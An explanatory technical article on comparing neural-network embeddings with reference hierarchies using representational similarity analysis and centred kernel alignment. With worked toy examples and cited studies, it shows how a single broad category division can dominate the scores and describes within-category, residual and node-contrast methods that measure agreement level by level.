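# How broad categories can dominate the measured similarity between embeddings and a reference hierarchy

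## What does it mean to compare an embedding with a hierarchy?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that represent the same items in different forms, such as a neural network and a brain, two neural networks, or a network and a handmade classification. An analyst measures the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. If the second system is a taxonomy, a high correlation does not necessarily mean that the network arranges its items as the taxonomy does.

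*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method, known as RSA, to solve a practical problem in neuroscience. Brain scanners measure activity in voxels, which are small cubes of tissue, whereas electrodes record single cells and computer models have artificial units. Comparing their activity directly would require knowing which voxel corresponds to which cell or unit. RSA instead compares distances between items, which requires no such matching. The idea draws on earlier work in the psychology of similarity, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1998 paper by Shimon Edelman alongside the 2008 paper. Researchers now use RSA on language models too. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) applied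 it to 339 saved training stages of two open models, Pythia and OLMo.

### From embeddings to a matrix of distances

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model assigns to an item. A language model stores its first embeddings in a table with one row for each token (a word or a piece of a word); in Pythia and OLMo, the table has 50,688 rows. Later layers of the model produce further vectors for the same word, and the layers of an image network produce vectors for a picture. Any of these vectors can serve as the embedding in an RSA. Each can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers.

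Similar items should then lie close together, but closeness can be measured in several ways. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Correlation distance, common in brain research, is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. The choice can matter because a few dimensions with very large values may dominate the result. To avoid this, Papadimitriou and Prince compared only the rank order of the numbers in each vector. When they repeated their semantic tests with Euclidean and cosine distance, the results were nearly identical.

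A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of the distances between every pair of items in one system. Its rows and columns list the same items in the same order. The matrix is symmetric, since dog is as far from cat as cat is from dog, and its diagonal is usually zero. For n items, it therefore contains n(n − 1)/2 separate distances.

For example, an invented two-dimensional embedding might place five words at these points: dog at (0, 0), cat at (0, 2), eagle at (1, 0), car at (6, 0) and boat at (6, 3). The Euclidean distance from dog to cat is 2, from dog to eagle 1, and from dog to boat √(6² + 3²), or about 6.71. The RDM records the distance for each of the ten pairs of words.

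### From a tree to a matrix of distances

A reference hierarchy is a tree of categories from outside the model that the analyst uses as the standard of comparison. For words, analysts usually choose WordNet, a lexical database of English. According to *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness* (Budanitsky and Hirst, 2006), WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and joins the sets by several kinds of link. The IS-A link (a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore) is the backbone of the noun network and accounts for close to 80% of the relations among nouns. Biologists can use the taxonomy of species, genera and families. Medicine has several hierarchies, including the International Classification of Diseases, whose codes run from broad chapters to single diagnoses, and the Medical Subject Headings, which are used for indexing articles.

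None of these comes with distances, so the analyst has to derive them. Tree distance is the distance between two items computed from the hierarchy, and most versions of it start from the lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest category that contains both items. In an example that Budanitsky and Hirst take from the linguist Philip Resnik, the lowest common ancestor of nickel and dime is coin, while that of nickel and credit card is medium of exchange, which is higher in the hierarchy.

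For the five words, suppose a much-shortened tree in the style of WordNet. Entity is the root, with animal and vehicle beneath it. Animal divides into mammal, which holds dog and cat, and bird, which holds eagle. Car and boat hang directly under vehicle. Write c for the lowest common ancestor of items a and b, len for the number of links between two nodes, and depth for the number of links from the root. Three common tree distances are then:

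Path length = len(a, c) + len(b, c)

Ancestor height = the number of links from c down to the deepest item below it

Wu-Palmer distance = 1 − 2·depth(c) / [len(a, c) + len(b, c) + 2·depth(c)]

In *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, Wu and Palmer (1994) devised the similarity in the last formula (the part after "1 −") to help a program choose Chinese translations for English verbs such as *break*. It scales the path between two items by the depth at which they meet, so paths of the same length give a higher similarity near the bottom of the tree than near the top. In a medical example from *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013), fever and diarrhoea are each two links below "signs and symptoms", which has a depth of 3, so their Wu-Palmer similarity is 6/(2 + 2 + 6), or 0.6.

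The ten pairs of the toy case come out as follows.

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Ancestor height | Path length | Wu-Palmer distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | mammal | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| dog, eagle | animal | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| cat, eagle | animal | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 2.24 |
| car, boat | vehicle | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| dog, car | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
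| dog, boat | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 6.71 |
| cat, car | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| cat, boat | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 6.08 |
| eagle, car | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| eagle, boat | entity | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.83 |

Path length and ancestor height put car and boat as close together as dog and cat. The Wu-Palmer distance puts car and boat further apart, because vehicle lies nearer the root than mammal. The measures differ because the items lie at different depths in the tree. If every item lay at the same depth D, a pair whose ancestor had height h would have path length 2h and Wu-Palmer distance h/D, and all three measures would give the same correlation with an embedding.

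Real hierarchies are rarely so regular, so the details of the computation affect the result. Wu and Palmer counted nodes, whereas many later authors count links. If the root has a depth of 1 instead of 0, the similarity of dog and cat rises from 0.67 to 0.75, and that of dog and car from 0 to 0.29. A WordNet concept can also have more than one parent, so there may be several candidates for the lowest common ancestor. The *WordNet::Similarity* software (Pedersen, Patwardhan and Michelizzi, 2004) offers three rules for choosing among them. A word such as *bank* has several senses, each at its own place in the tree, but a language model's embedding table has a single row for the token. Budanitsky and Hirst describe the convention of scoring two words by their most closely related pair of senses.

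Links may not be a sensible unit of distance at all. Budanitsky and Hirst contrast two links that WordNet represents in the same way: rabbit ears IS-A television antenna, a small step in meaning, and white elephant IS-A possession, a very large one. Tree distance is one way to interpret the hierarchy, and an embedding can differ from it without being wrong about the words.

Ancestor height takes very few distinct values, which matters for RSA. It can have no more values than the tree has levels, however many items there are. In the table, ten pairs share three heights, and six of the pairs tie at the maximum. A thousand nouns make 499,500 pairs, but the noun hierarchy that Budanitsky and Hirst describe is at most 16 nodes deep, so there are about 16 possible heights and an average of about 31,000 pairs at each. In an embedding, by contrast, two pairs hardly ever have exactly the same distance.

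### Computing the score

With both matrices in hand, the analyst copies out the entries above the diagonal of each, in the same order, and gets two lists of equal length. For the toy case these are the ancestor heights and the embedding distances in the table. The RSA score is the correlation between the lists. With tᵢ for the tree distance of pair i, dᵢ for its embedding distance and a bar for the mean, the Pearson version is:

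r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]

The mean height is 2.4 and the mean embedding distance is 4.42. In the formula for r, the sum in the numerator is 13.27 and the two sums in the denominator are 6.40 and 40.79, so r is 0.82.

The Spearman version replaces each distance with its rank and then applies the same formula. Tied pairs share the average of the ranks they occupy. The six pairs that meet at entity would fill ranks 5 to 10, so each receives 7.5. The resulting correlation is 0.80. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014) recommend rank correlations in general, because there is seldom reason to expect distances in one system to be a linear function of distances in the other. Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) note that dissimilarities usually lack units, so a model can predict their ratios or their order but not their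 values. When a tree produces many ties, Nili and colleagues prefer the rank coefficient Kendall's τ-a, because the common ones overrate models made of a few categories.

*Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* warns that the diagonal must be left out of the calculation. Every item is at distance zero from itself in both systems, so agreement there carries no information. In the toy case, adding the five zeros to each list would raise the Pearson score from 0.82 to 0.93.

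The reference hierarchy can have just one level of categories. Papadimitriou and Prince built one of their RDMs from parts of speech, with distance 0 between words of the same class and 1 between all others, and correlated it with the embedding distances using Kendall's τ. They caution against expecting a high absolute score from such a simple scheme, and they only compare correlations across schemes or stages of training.

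### Centred kernel alignment

Many studies of neural networks report centred kernel alignment (CKA) in place of an RSA correlation. It starts from similarities. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the embeddings of every pair of items, and L the corresponding matrix for the second system. The centring matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of n ones, removes row and column means when it multiplies a matrix on both sides. Kornblith and colleagues, who brought the measure into wide use for comparing networks, give the definition:

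HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)]

HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between two sets of variables, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the quotient is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long vector. This score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating an embedding or stretching it evenly in all directions doesn't change it.

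A tree fits into this scheme if L holds the depth of each pair's lowest common ancestor. That depth is the number of categories below the root that contain both items, counting each item as a category of its own, and a count of shared memberships is an inner product. For the five words, the resulting CKA is 0.86, close to the RSA score. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) credits Diedrichsen and colleagues with showing that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, when RSA applies a whitening correction to the RDM.

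With plain inner products and centred embeddings X and Y, one row per item, the formula reduces to:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote this expression in terms of principal components, the directions along which the items vary most. Each component of one system contributes according to its overlap with each component of the other, weighted by the variance that both explain. Directions with little variance barely affect the result, so a switch from RSA to CKA is no protection against a score that rests on one large contrast.

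### Broad divisions and fine-grained relations

A broad division is a split near the top of the hierarchy, such as animate versus inanimate or, in the toy tree, animal versus vehicle. Fine-grained relations are the differences in similarity among items inside one broad category, such as whether dog is nearer to cat than to eagle. An RSA score is computed from a single list of pairs that reflects both kinds of structure, so the correlation does not show how much each contributed.

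*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used 96 images, half animate and half inanimate. Of the 4,560 possible pairs, 2,304 match an animate image with an inanimate one. An RSA correlation summarizes all the pairs in a single number, and we can't tell from that number which pairs produced it. In the five-word embedding, dog is closer to eagle than to cat, and car and boat are farther apart than any two animals. Both contradict the tree's ancestor heights. The score is still 0.82 because the six animal-vehicle pairs have large distances in both the embedding and the tree. An embedding that ordered the animals correctly but had more scatter among those six distances could also have scored 0.82.

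## How can one broad division produce a high correlation?

We can calculate the effect exactly in a slightly larger toy example, a tree of eight nouns split into living things and artefacts. Living things divide into mammals (dog, cat) and birds (robin, penguin), and artefacts into tools (hammer, saw) and vehicles (car, bus). The tree distance is 1 for siblings such as dog and cat, 2 for other pairs within the same half, and 3 for pairs in different halves.

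Suppose an embedding also keeps living things 3 units from artefacts but groups the nouns differently inside each half. Its closest pairs, at distance 1, are dog with robin, cat with penguin, hammer with car, and saw with bus. Every other pair inside a half is at distance 2. The 28 pairs fall into four kinds.

| Kind of pair | Example | Number of pairs | Tree distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
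| Siblings in the tree | dog, cat | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Closest pairs in the embedding | dog, robin | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Other pairs inside a half | dog, penguin | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs across the halves | dog, hammer | 16 | 3 | 3 |

Both matrices have a mean distance of 2.43, and the squared deviations from that mean sum to 14.86 in each. The cross-products of the deviations sum to 10.86, so the Pearson correlation is 10.86/14.86, or 0.73. The Spearman correlation is 0.90. But for the 12 pairs inside the halves, the Pearson correlation is −0.5, and none of the tree's four sibling pairs is a closest pair in the embedding.

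This is the worst possible arrangement. With four 1s and eight 2s to place inside the halves, the correlation there can't fall below −0.5, so no embedding with these distances and this broad division could score less than 0.73. Choosing the closest pairs inside each half at random would give an average score of 0.82. Whatever the embedding gets right or wrong about mammals, birds, tools and vehicles can only move the score between 0.73 and 1.

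The opposite error lowers the correlation far more. Suppose an embedding gets all four sibling pairs right but puts mammals with tools in one half and birds with vehicles in the other, again using distances 1, 2 and 3. Its Pearson correlation with the tree is 0.46 and its Spearman correlation is 0.20.

### Splitting the covariance

The law of total covariance shows where the 0.73 comes from. Let t be the tree distance of a pair, d its embedding distance, and z a marker that is 1 if the pair crosses the broad division and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

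cov(t, d) = E[cov(t, d | z)] + cov(E[t | z], E[d | z])

The first term on the right is the average covariance among pairs of the same kind. The second comes entirely from the difference in mean distance between the two kinds. Multiplying by the number of pairs turns the covariances into sums:

Σ(t − t̄)(d − d̄) = (n₀n₁/n)·gₜ·g_d + C₀ + C₁

Here n₀ is the number of pairs inside either half, n₁ is the number that cross between the halves, and n is the total. The gaps gₜ and g_d are the differences in mean distance between crossing and inside pairs, in the tree and the embedding respectively. C₀ and C₁ are the sums of cross-products for inside and crossing pairs, with distances measured from each group's own means.

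For the eight nouns, the mean distance in both matrices is 1.67 for inside pairs and 3 for crossing pairs, a gap of 1.33. The broad division therefore contributes (12 × 16/28) × 1.33², which is +12.19. The sixteen crossing pairs contribute nothing further because they all have the same distance.

Among the inside pairs, each of the four sibling pairs is 0.67 below the inside mean in the tree and 0.33 above it in the embedding, for a product of −0.22. The four closest pairs in the embedding are 0.33 above the mean in the tree and 0.67 below it in the embedding, so they also give −0.22 each. The remaining four give +0.11 each. The inside pairs therefore sum to −1.33, which reduces the total from 12.19 to 10.86.

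The squared deviations split in the same way: of the 14.86, the broad division accounts for 12.19 and the inside pairs for 2.67. The division thus holds 82% of the variation in each matrix. Writing w for that share and r_in for the correlation inside the halves, we get:

r = w + (1 − w)·r_in = 0.82 + 0.18 × (−0.5) = 0.73

This short form applies only when the variation is split in the same proportions in both matrices, as it is here. The score changes little with the inside correlation because that correlation has a weight of only 0.18.

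Ranking the distances increases the broad division's influence in this example. The sixteen crossing pairs tie at rank 20.5, the eight pairs at distance 2 tie at 8.5, and the four at distance 1 tie at 2.5. The step from distance 2 to 3 is now twice as large as the step from 1 to 2, because more pairs are tied at the upper distances. The broad division's share of the variation rises from 82% to 93%, and the score rises with it. Kendall's τ-a, the coefficient that Nili and colleagues prefer for tied models, is 0.47, which is less modest than it looks because the tree's score with itself is only 0.59.

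### When two systems share one division and nothing else

The same reasoning gives a formula for systems of any size. Suppose that in each of two RDMs, pairs that cross the division are on average a units farther apart than pairs that don't. Around those two averages the distances vary with standard deviation s, and the variation in one matrix has no relation to the variation in the other. Let p be the share of pairs that cross. The marker z then has variance p(1 − p), so the gap contributes a²p(1 − p) to the covariance of the matrices and the same amount to the variance of each. The remaining variation adds s² to each variance and nothing to the covariance. Hence:

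r = a²p(1 − p) / (a²p(1 − p) + s²)

For the 96 images in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2,304 of the 4,560 pairs cross the division between animate and inanimate, so p is 0.505. If the gap is three times the spread, r is 0.69, even though the two systems agree only on which images are animate. When the division separates 10 items from 90, only 900 of the 4,950 pairs cross it, so p is 0.18 and the same gap gives an r of 0.57.

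| Gap between the kinds of pair | r for 48 items against 48 | r for 10 items against 90 |
|---|---|---|
| a = s | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| a = 2s | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| a = 3s | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| a = 5s | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The term p(1 − p) is largest when half the pairs cross the division, which is nearly the case when the items split evenly. A researcher who balances a stimulus set between two broad categories therefore gives that division the most influence on the score. Adding more nouns or pictures in the same proportions makes the estimate of r more precise without lowering it.

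Two systems rarely have equal gaps and spreads. If the division accounts for a share w₁ of the variation in one matrix and w₂ in the other, the formula becomes r = √(w₁w₂). Neuroscientists often compare a measured RDM with an idealized one. *An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG* (2019) describes an idealized animacy model, with distance 0 between objects of the same category and 1 between an animate and an inanimate object. Such a model has no variation besides the division, so its w is 1. It would correlate at √0.69, or 0.83, with a measured RDM that has a = 3s and an even split, while two such measured RDMs would correlate at 0.69.

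If the systems also agree inside the categories, the formula is again w + (1 − w)·r_in, where r_in is now the correlation of the distances around their averages. With an even split and a = 3s, an r_in of 0.3 raises the score from 0.69 to 0.78. With the same split, the score is also 0.78 when a = 3.8s and r_in is 0, so distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measurement at each level of the tree.

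### The same effect in CKA

The version of CKA that Kornblith and colleagues wrote in terms of principal components shows how heavily a large contrast counts:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²)

Each uᵢ is a direction in one system, meaning a pattern of high and low values across the items, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along that direction. The vⱼ and μⱼ are the directions and eigenvalues of the other system. The overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, so a direction that both systems share, with eigenvalue λ in each, adds λ² to the numerator.

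Suppose two systems share one direction with eigenvalue 3, and each also has nine directions with eigenvalue 1, all at right angles to the other system's nine (this requires at least 20 items). The shared direction holds 3 of each system's 12 units of variance, or 25%. CKA is 0.5, because its numerator is 3² = 9 and its denominator is 9 + 9 × 1² = 18. Doubling the shared eigenvalue to 6 raises its share of the variance to 40% and CKA to 0.8.

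The same thing happens with the eight nouns. In a space with enough dimensions, one can place eight points at exactly the tree's distances from one another, and another eight at the embedding's. The contrast between living things and artefacts accounts for 60% of the variance in each set, and the CKA between the sets is 0.91. Without that contrast, it would be 0.29. CKA is never negative, so it also can't show that, within each half, the embedding's distances tend to decrease as the tree's increase.

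RSA with Euclidean distances has a similar bias, because directions with more variance contribute more to the distance between two points. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) groups RSA with other variance-weighted measures, including the regression models that predict brain responses from a network's features.

Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large components, and a measure that ignores size would score two networks that share only large components the same as two that share only small ones. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that ignores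 size, found it 10.6% of the time when scored by mean squared correlation. That version of CCA would still give 0.1 in the example with ten directions, which looks like a fairer account of one shared direction in ten.

The matched layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, mainly shared the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the last layer before the classifier, which has 64 units, the networks shared about ten directions, as many as there are classes. CKA can thus be good at recognizing corresponding layers and still give little information about relations among the items within a class.

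### Why the top division is often the largest

The formulas don't require the large contrast to lie at the top of the hierarchy, but a theory of how networks learn gives a reason to expect it there. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) developed this theory in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain an earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland. In that simulation, a network learning about living things first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

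They analysed a deep linear network, which passes its input through two successive tables of weights with no nonlinear step between them. The network receives an item, such as canary, and must produce the item's properties, such as "can fly". The correlations between items and properties determine what it can learn. The singular value decomposition breaks these correlations into separate patterns, each of which links a contrast among the items with a contrast among the properties. The singular value s of a pattern measures its strength.

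Saxe and colleagues simulated a small case with four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All four share one property, the animals share another, the plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. An animal and a plant differ in their group properties and their individual ones, while the canary and the salmon differ only in their individual ones. The singular value of the animal-plant contrast is √3, or about 1.73, times that of the canary-salmon contrast.

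The singular value determines how fast the network learns. If a(t) is the strength that a pattern has reached in the network at time t, and a₀ its small starting strength, then:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped: it stays near zero for a while, then climbs quickly to s. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. For singular values of 1.73 and 1, and a₀ = 0.0001, there is a moment (t = 3.5τ) when the network has acquired 91% of the broad contrast and only 10% of the finer one. In a network with a single table of weights, by contrast, all patterns develop at about the same pace, so depth is what creates the sequence.

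The embedding follows the same curve. In the network's middle layer, item i's position along contrast α is √a_α(t) times the item's value in that contrast, so the variance along the contrast is proportional to a_α(t). Broad contrasts therefore dominate the distances early in training, when the embedding has almost no other structure. They are still the largest single contrasts at the end of training, when each a_α has reached its singular value.

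To show that this holds beyond a handmade table, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by a process that resembles evolution. Each property starts at the root of a tree as +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small probability of flipping at each link. Two items that part company near the root end up with fewer properties in common. In a regular tree, the eigenvalue for the contrast between a category C and its sibling category is:

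λ = (similarity of an item to all members of C, itself included) − (its similarity to all members of the sibling category)

With a flip probability of 0.15, the value used in one simulation, the eight nouns would have similarities of 0.49 for siblings, 0.24 for non-siblings in the same half, and 0.12 for nouns in different halves. The contrast between living things and artefacts has an eigenvalue of 1.50, compared with 1.01 for mammals against birds and 0.51 for dog against cat. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, which are 1.22, 1.00 and 0.71.

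The order is as the theory requires, but the top division does not dominate. There is one contrast between the halves, two between the categories inside them and four between siblings. At the end of training, the broad contrast would account for only about a fifth of the variance in the middle layer, after centring removes the pattern common to all eight nouns. For a broad division to dominate a correlation as it did in the worked example, something else has to enlarge it. Training may have stopped before the finer contrasts developed, or the broad categories may differ in more properties than this process gives them. The stages are further apart in larger trees, because the time needed to learn a level grows with the square root of the number of categories there. If similarity changes by equal steps between neighbouring levels, a level with fifty times as many categories takes about seven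 times as long to learn.

### The assumptions and how far they hold

The solution applies to a linear network trained on squared error with a small learning rate. The starting weights must be small and random, so that the two tables begin with about equal strength and the patterns don't interfere with one another. A network that has already learned a lot when training begins can develop very differently. The inputs must also be uncorrelated, as if each item had its own arbitrary label. Photographs don't meet this condition, because two dogs look alike before any learning.

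The size of the starting weights matters for RSA in particular. Saxe and colleagues showed that two networks with small starting weights arrive at nearly identical similarity matrices, while networks with large starting weights can learn the same properties but arrive at different matrices.

Even when all these conditions hold, the network may learn a lower-level contrast first. The eigenvalue formula subtracts similarity to the sibling category, so a contrast is stronger when its two sides have opposite properties. Suppose that, among the eight nouns, siblings had a similarity of 0.5, other pairs within the same half had −0.3, and pairs from different halves had 0. The contrast between mammals and birds would then have an eigenvalue of 2.1, compared with 0.9 for the contrast between living things and artefacts, so the network would learn to separate mammals from birds first. Saxe and colleagues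 suggest that this may explain why people often learn and use names at a middle level, such as *bird*, more readily than *animal* or *robin*. Data can also contain contrasts that cut across the tree, such as male and female, and when the network learns them also depends on their strength.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, later tested a network closer to a language model. They trained a small transformer to complete sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, it had separated animals from plants. Finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200. This order agrees with the theory even though the network is nonlinear and trains on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. However, the mathematical link to Saxe and colleagues covers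 only squared error. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also assume an embedding with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, while language models in practice have fewer.

In another of their experiments, which used unequal classes, the network separated the two common classes before it recognized the rare ones, so frequency can have the same effect as breadth. In samples from a collection of children's stories and from Wikipedia, the strongest patterns had no clear meaning individually, but combinations of five to seven of them picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. The largest division among a language model's words may therefore be grammatical, and a taxonomy of nouns doesn't contain such a division.

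Broad structure may also fade during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) built three artificial tasks in which no two inputs had the same label. Early in training, the embeddings still clustered by attributes the inputs shared. The researchers call this geometry transient in the paper's subtitle, which suggests that the score against a hierarchy can depend on when training stopped.

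Besides early learning, the simplicity of a feature can enlarge a contrast. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple network trained to report two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction, CKA would give the easy one about a hundred times the weight. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, as expected if early learning enlarges a feature. It didn't close completely, because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that spread the variance over different directions.

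These features are easy and hard rather than broad and fine, so the experiment doesn't test the theory of hierarchies directly. But it does show how such an imbalance affects RSA. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, over two sets of features, even appeared less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

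## How can the agreement be measured level by level?

To study one level of the hierarchy, an analyst has to select the pairs relevant to it or remove the influence of the other levels. The eight-noun example is a good test of these methods because its embedding scores 0.73 despite getting every sibling pair wrong.

### Correlating only pairs that share a category

The within-category correlation is the RSA correlation over pairs whose two items share a category. The analyst picks a division, discards every pair that crosses it, and computes the correlation separately in each category.

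For the eight nouns, the six pairs inside living things give −0.5, and so do the six inside artefacts.

Pooling the pairs from several categories into one list can hide disagreement within each category. Suppose both systems placed every pair of artefacts 1 unit further apart than they do now. The correlation within each half would still be −0.5, but the correlation across the pooled list of 12 pairs would be +0.29, because artefacts would be more spread out than living things in both systems. Computing a correlation for each category and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

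Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, applied the method to 5,000 English nouns in eight language models. They compared the models' internal vectors with similarities derived from the models' own answers in two word tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a cue and a list of 16 words, and picked the two most related to the cue. In free association, it produced five words of its own. Over all nouns, the forced-choice similarities correlated with the internal vectors at 0.43 and the free-association similarities at 0.18. To check whether this difference came from separating broad classes of nouns, Schiekiera and colleagues repeated the analysis within each of WordNet's supersenses, such as animal, food and cognition. Forced choice scored higher in 20 of the 21 classes and tied in the other, so its advantage doesn't depend on separating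 the classes.

The classes differ greatly in size. Among the ten largest, phenomenon has 58 nouns, which make 1,653 pairs, and person has 849, which make 359,976 pairs. In the toy tree, mammals have only one pair, and a correlation needs at least three to be informative.

A correlation computed within one category still combines all the levels below it. A high score among living things could come entirely from the split between mammals and birds, just as a high overall score can come from the split between living and nonliving things. The analyst can repeat the procedure within mammals, but each step down leaves fewer pairs.

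### Regressing the categories out of both matrices

Residual RSA keeps all the pairs and subtracts what the categories predict. It uses a category model, a set of block-shaped RDMs with one for each division. In the simplest version, each block-shaped RDM has a 1 for pairs that cross the division and a 0 for pairs that don't. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the first system's distances from the category model and a constant.
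2. Do the same for the second system.
3. Subtract the predicted distances from the actual ones in each system.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

The result is the partial correlation of the two RDMs, given the category model.

For the eight nouns, the model needs one predictor, the marker z from the covariance formula. For each matrix, the regression predicts the mean distance of each kind of pair. The crossing pairs then have residuals of zero, and the correlation between the two matrices' residuals across all 28 pairs is −0.5.

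The residual correlation equals the within-category correlation only because the embedding places all crossing pairs at exactly the same distance. If those 16 distances varied around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the within-category correlation would still be −0.5, but the residual correlation would shrink to −0.32, because the tree has no matching variation among crossing pairs. Keeping the crossing pairs can be an advantage when the reference is a second measured RDM, such as one from human judgments. Both RDMs might show, for instance, that penguins are more like buses than like saws.

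*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to remove a different shared influence. Images that look alike as raw pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, even a random one. The paper therefore regresses the similarities of the raw images out of both networks' similarity matrices. In a demonstration with 20 photographs, two networks with heavily randomized weights had a CKA of 0.99 in the first layer, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on a related task. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

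In a larger test, Cui and colleagues counted how often each measure gave a pair of trained networks a significantly higher similarity score than pairs of random ones. In the first of eight blocks of layers, plain RSA did this for 18% or 88% of the trained pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, and corrected RSA did it for all of them. From the fourth block on, neither version did it for any pair. Removing a confounder can reveal similarity that it had hidden, but may not leave enough signal to detect.

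Two details of their procedure must change for a category model. Their regression formula has no constant. Without one, a zero-one marker would reduce the crossing distances to zero and leave the inside distances unchanged, so the residual correlation for the eight nouns would be +0.82. They also rank the residuals before correlating them, which changes the correlation in the toy example from −0.5 to −0.34 because the crossing pairs no longer lie at the mean.

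Categories can also differ in how close together their members are, which a single marker for crossing pairs can't represent. In the variant where both systems place artefacts 1 unit further apart, residual RSA with only that marker gives +0.29, the same misleading value as pooling. Adding a second predictor, set to 1 for every pair of artefacts, brings the result back to −0.5. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013), Mur, Meys and colleagues included predictors of this kind in the category model they fitted to brain responses and human judgments.

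When the reference is a tree, the method can remove only the upper levels. If the category model also has a predictor for pairs that cross between the four small categories, it reproduces the tree distances of the eight nouns perfectly. The tree's residuals are then all zero, which leaves nothing to correlate.

### Comparing mean distances at each node

The same difficulty arises if an analyst computes a correlation over only the pairs that one node separates, meaning the pairs whose lowest common ancestor is that node. By ancestor height, these pairs all have the same distance. In the toy tree, the 16 pairs from dog–hammer to penguin–bus all have a distance of 3. A correlation divides by the standard deviation of each list, and the standard deviation of the tree distances is zero, so the correlation is undefined. The tree doesn't predict which of the 16 embedding distances should be larger,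 so no pattern among them can count for or against it.

Pairs with the same ancestor may have different path lengths when some branches are deeper than others. But this difference reflects only how many steps the taxonomy has in each branch, which analysts seldom want to test.

The tree does predict that the pairs a node separates are further apart than the pairs below it. A node contrast measures this:

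Δ(c) = (mean distance of pairs that c separates) − (mean distance of pairs that lie inside one child of c)

At the root of the noun tree, the embedding's contrast is +1.33, the gap g_d from the covariance formula. At the node for living things, the four pairs that join a mammal to a bird have distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The two pairs inside its children, dog–cat and robin–penguin, both have a distance of 2, so the contrast is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The node for artefacts has the same contrast. In the tree's distances, the contrast is +1.33 at the root and +1 at both nodes below it. The embedding's contrast therefore matches the tree's at the root but has the opposite sign at the next level.

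The four lowest categories have no contrast because their children are single nouns. For the other categories, the method shows which branches do not match the tree, whereas a residual correlation gives only one number for everything below the division.

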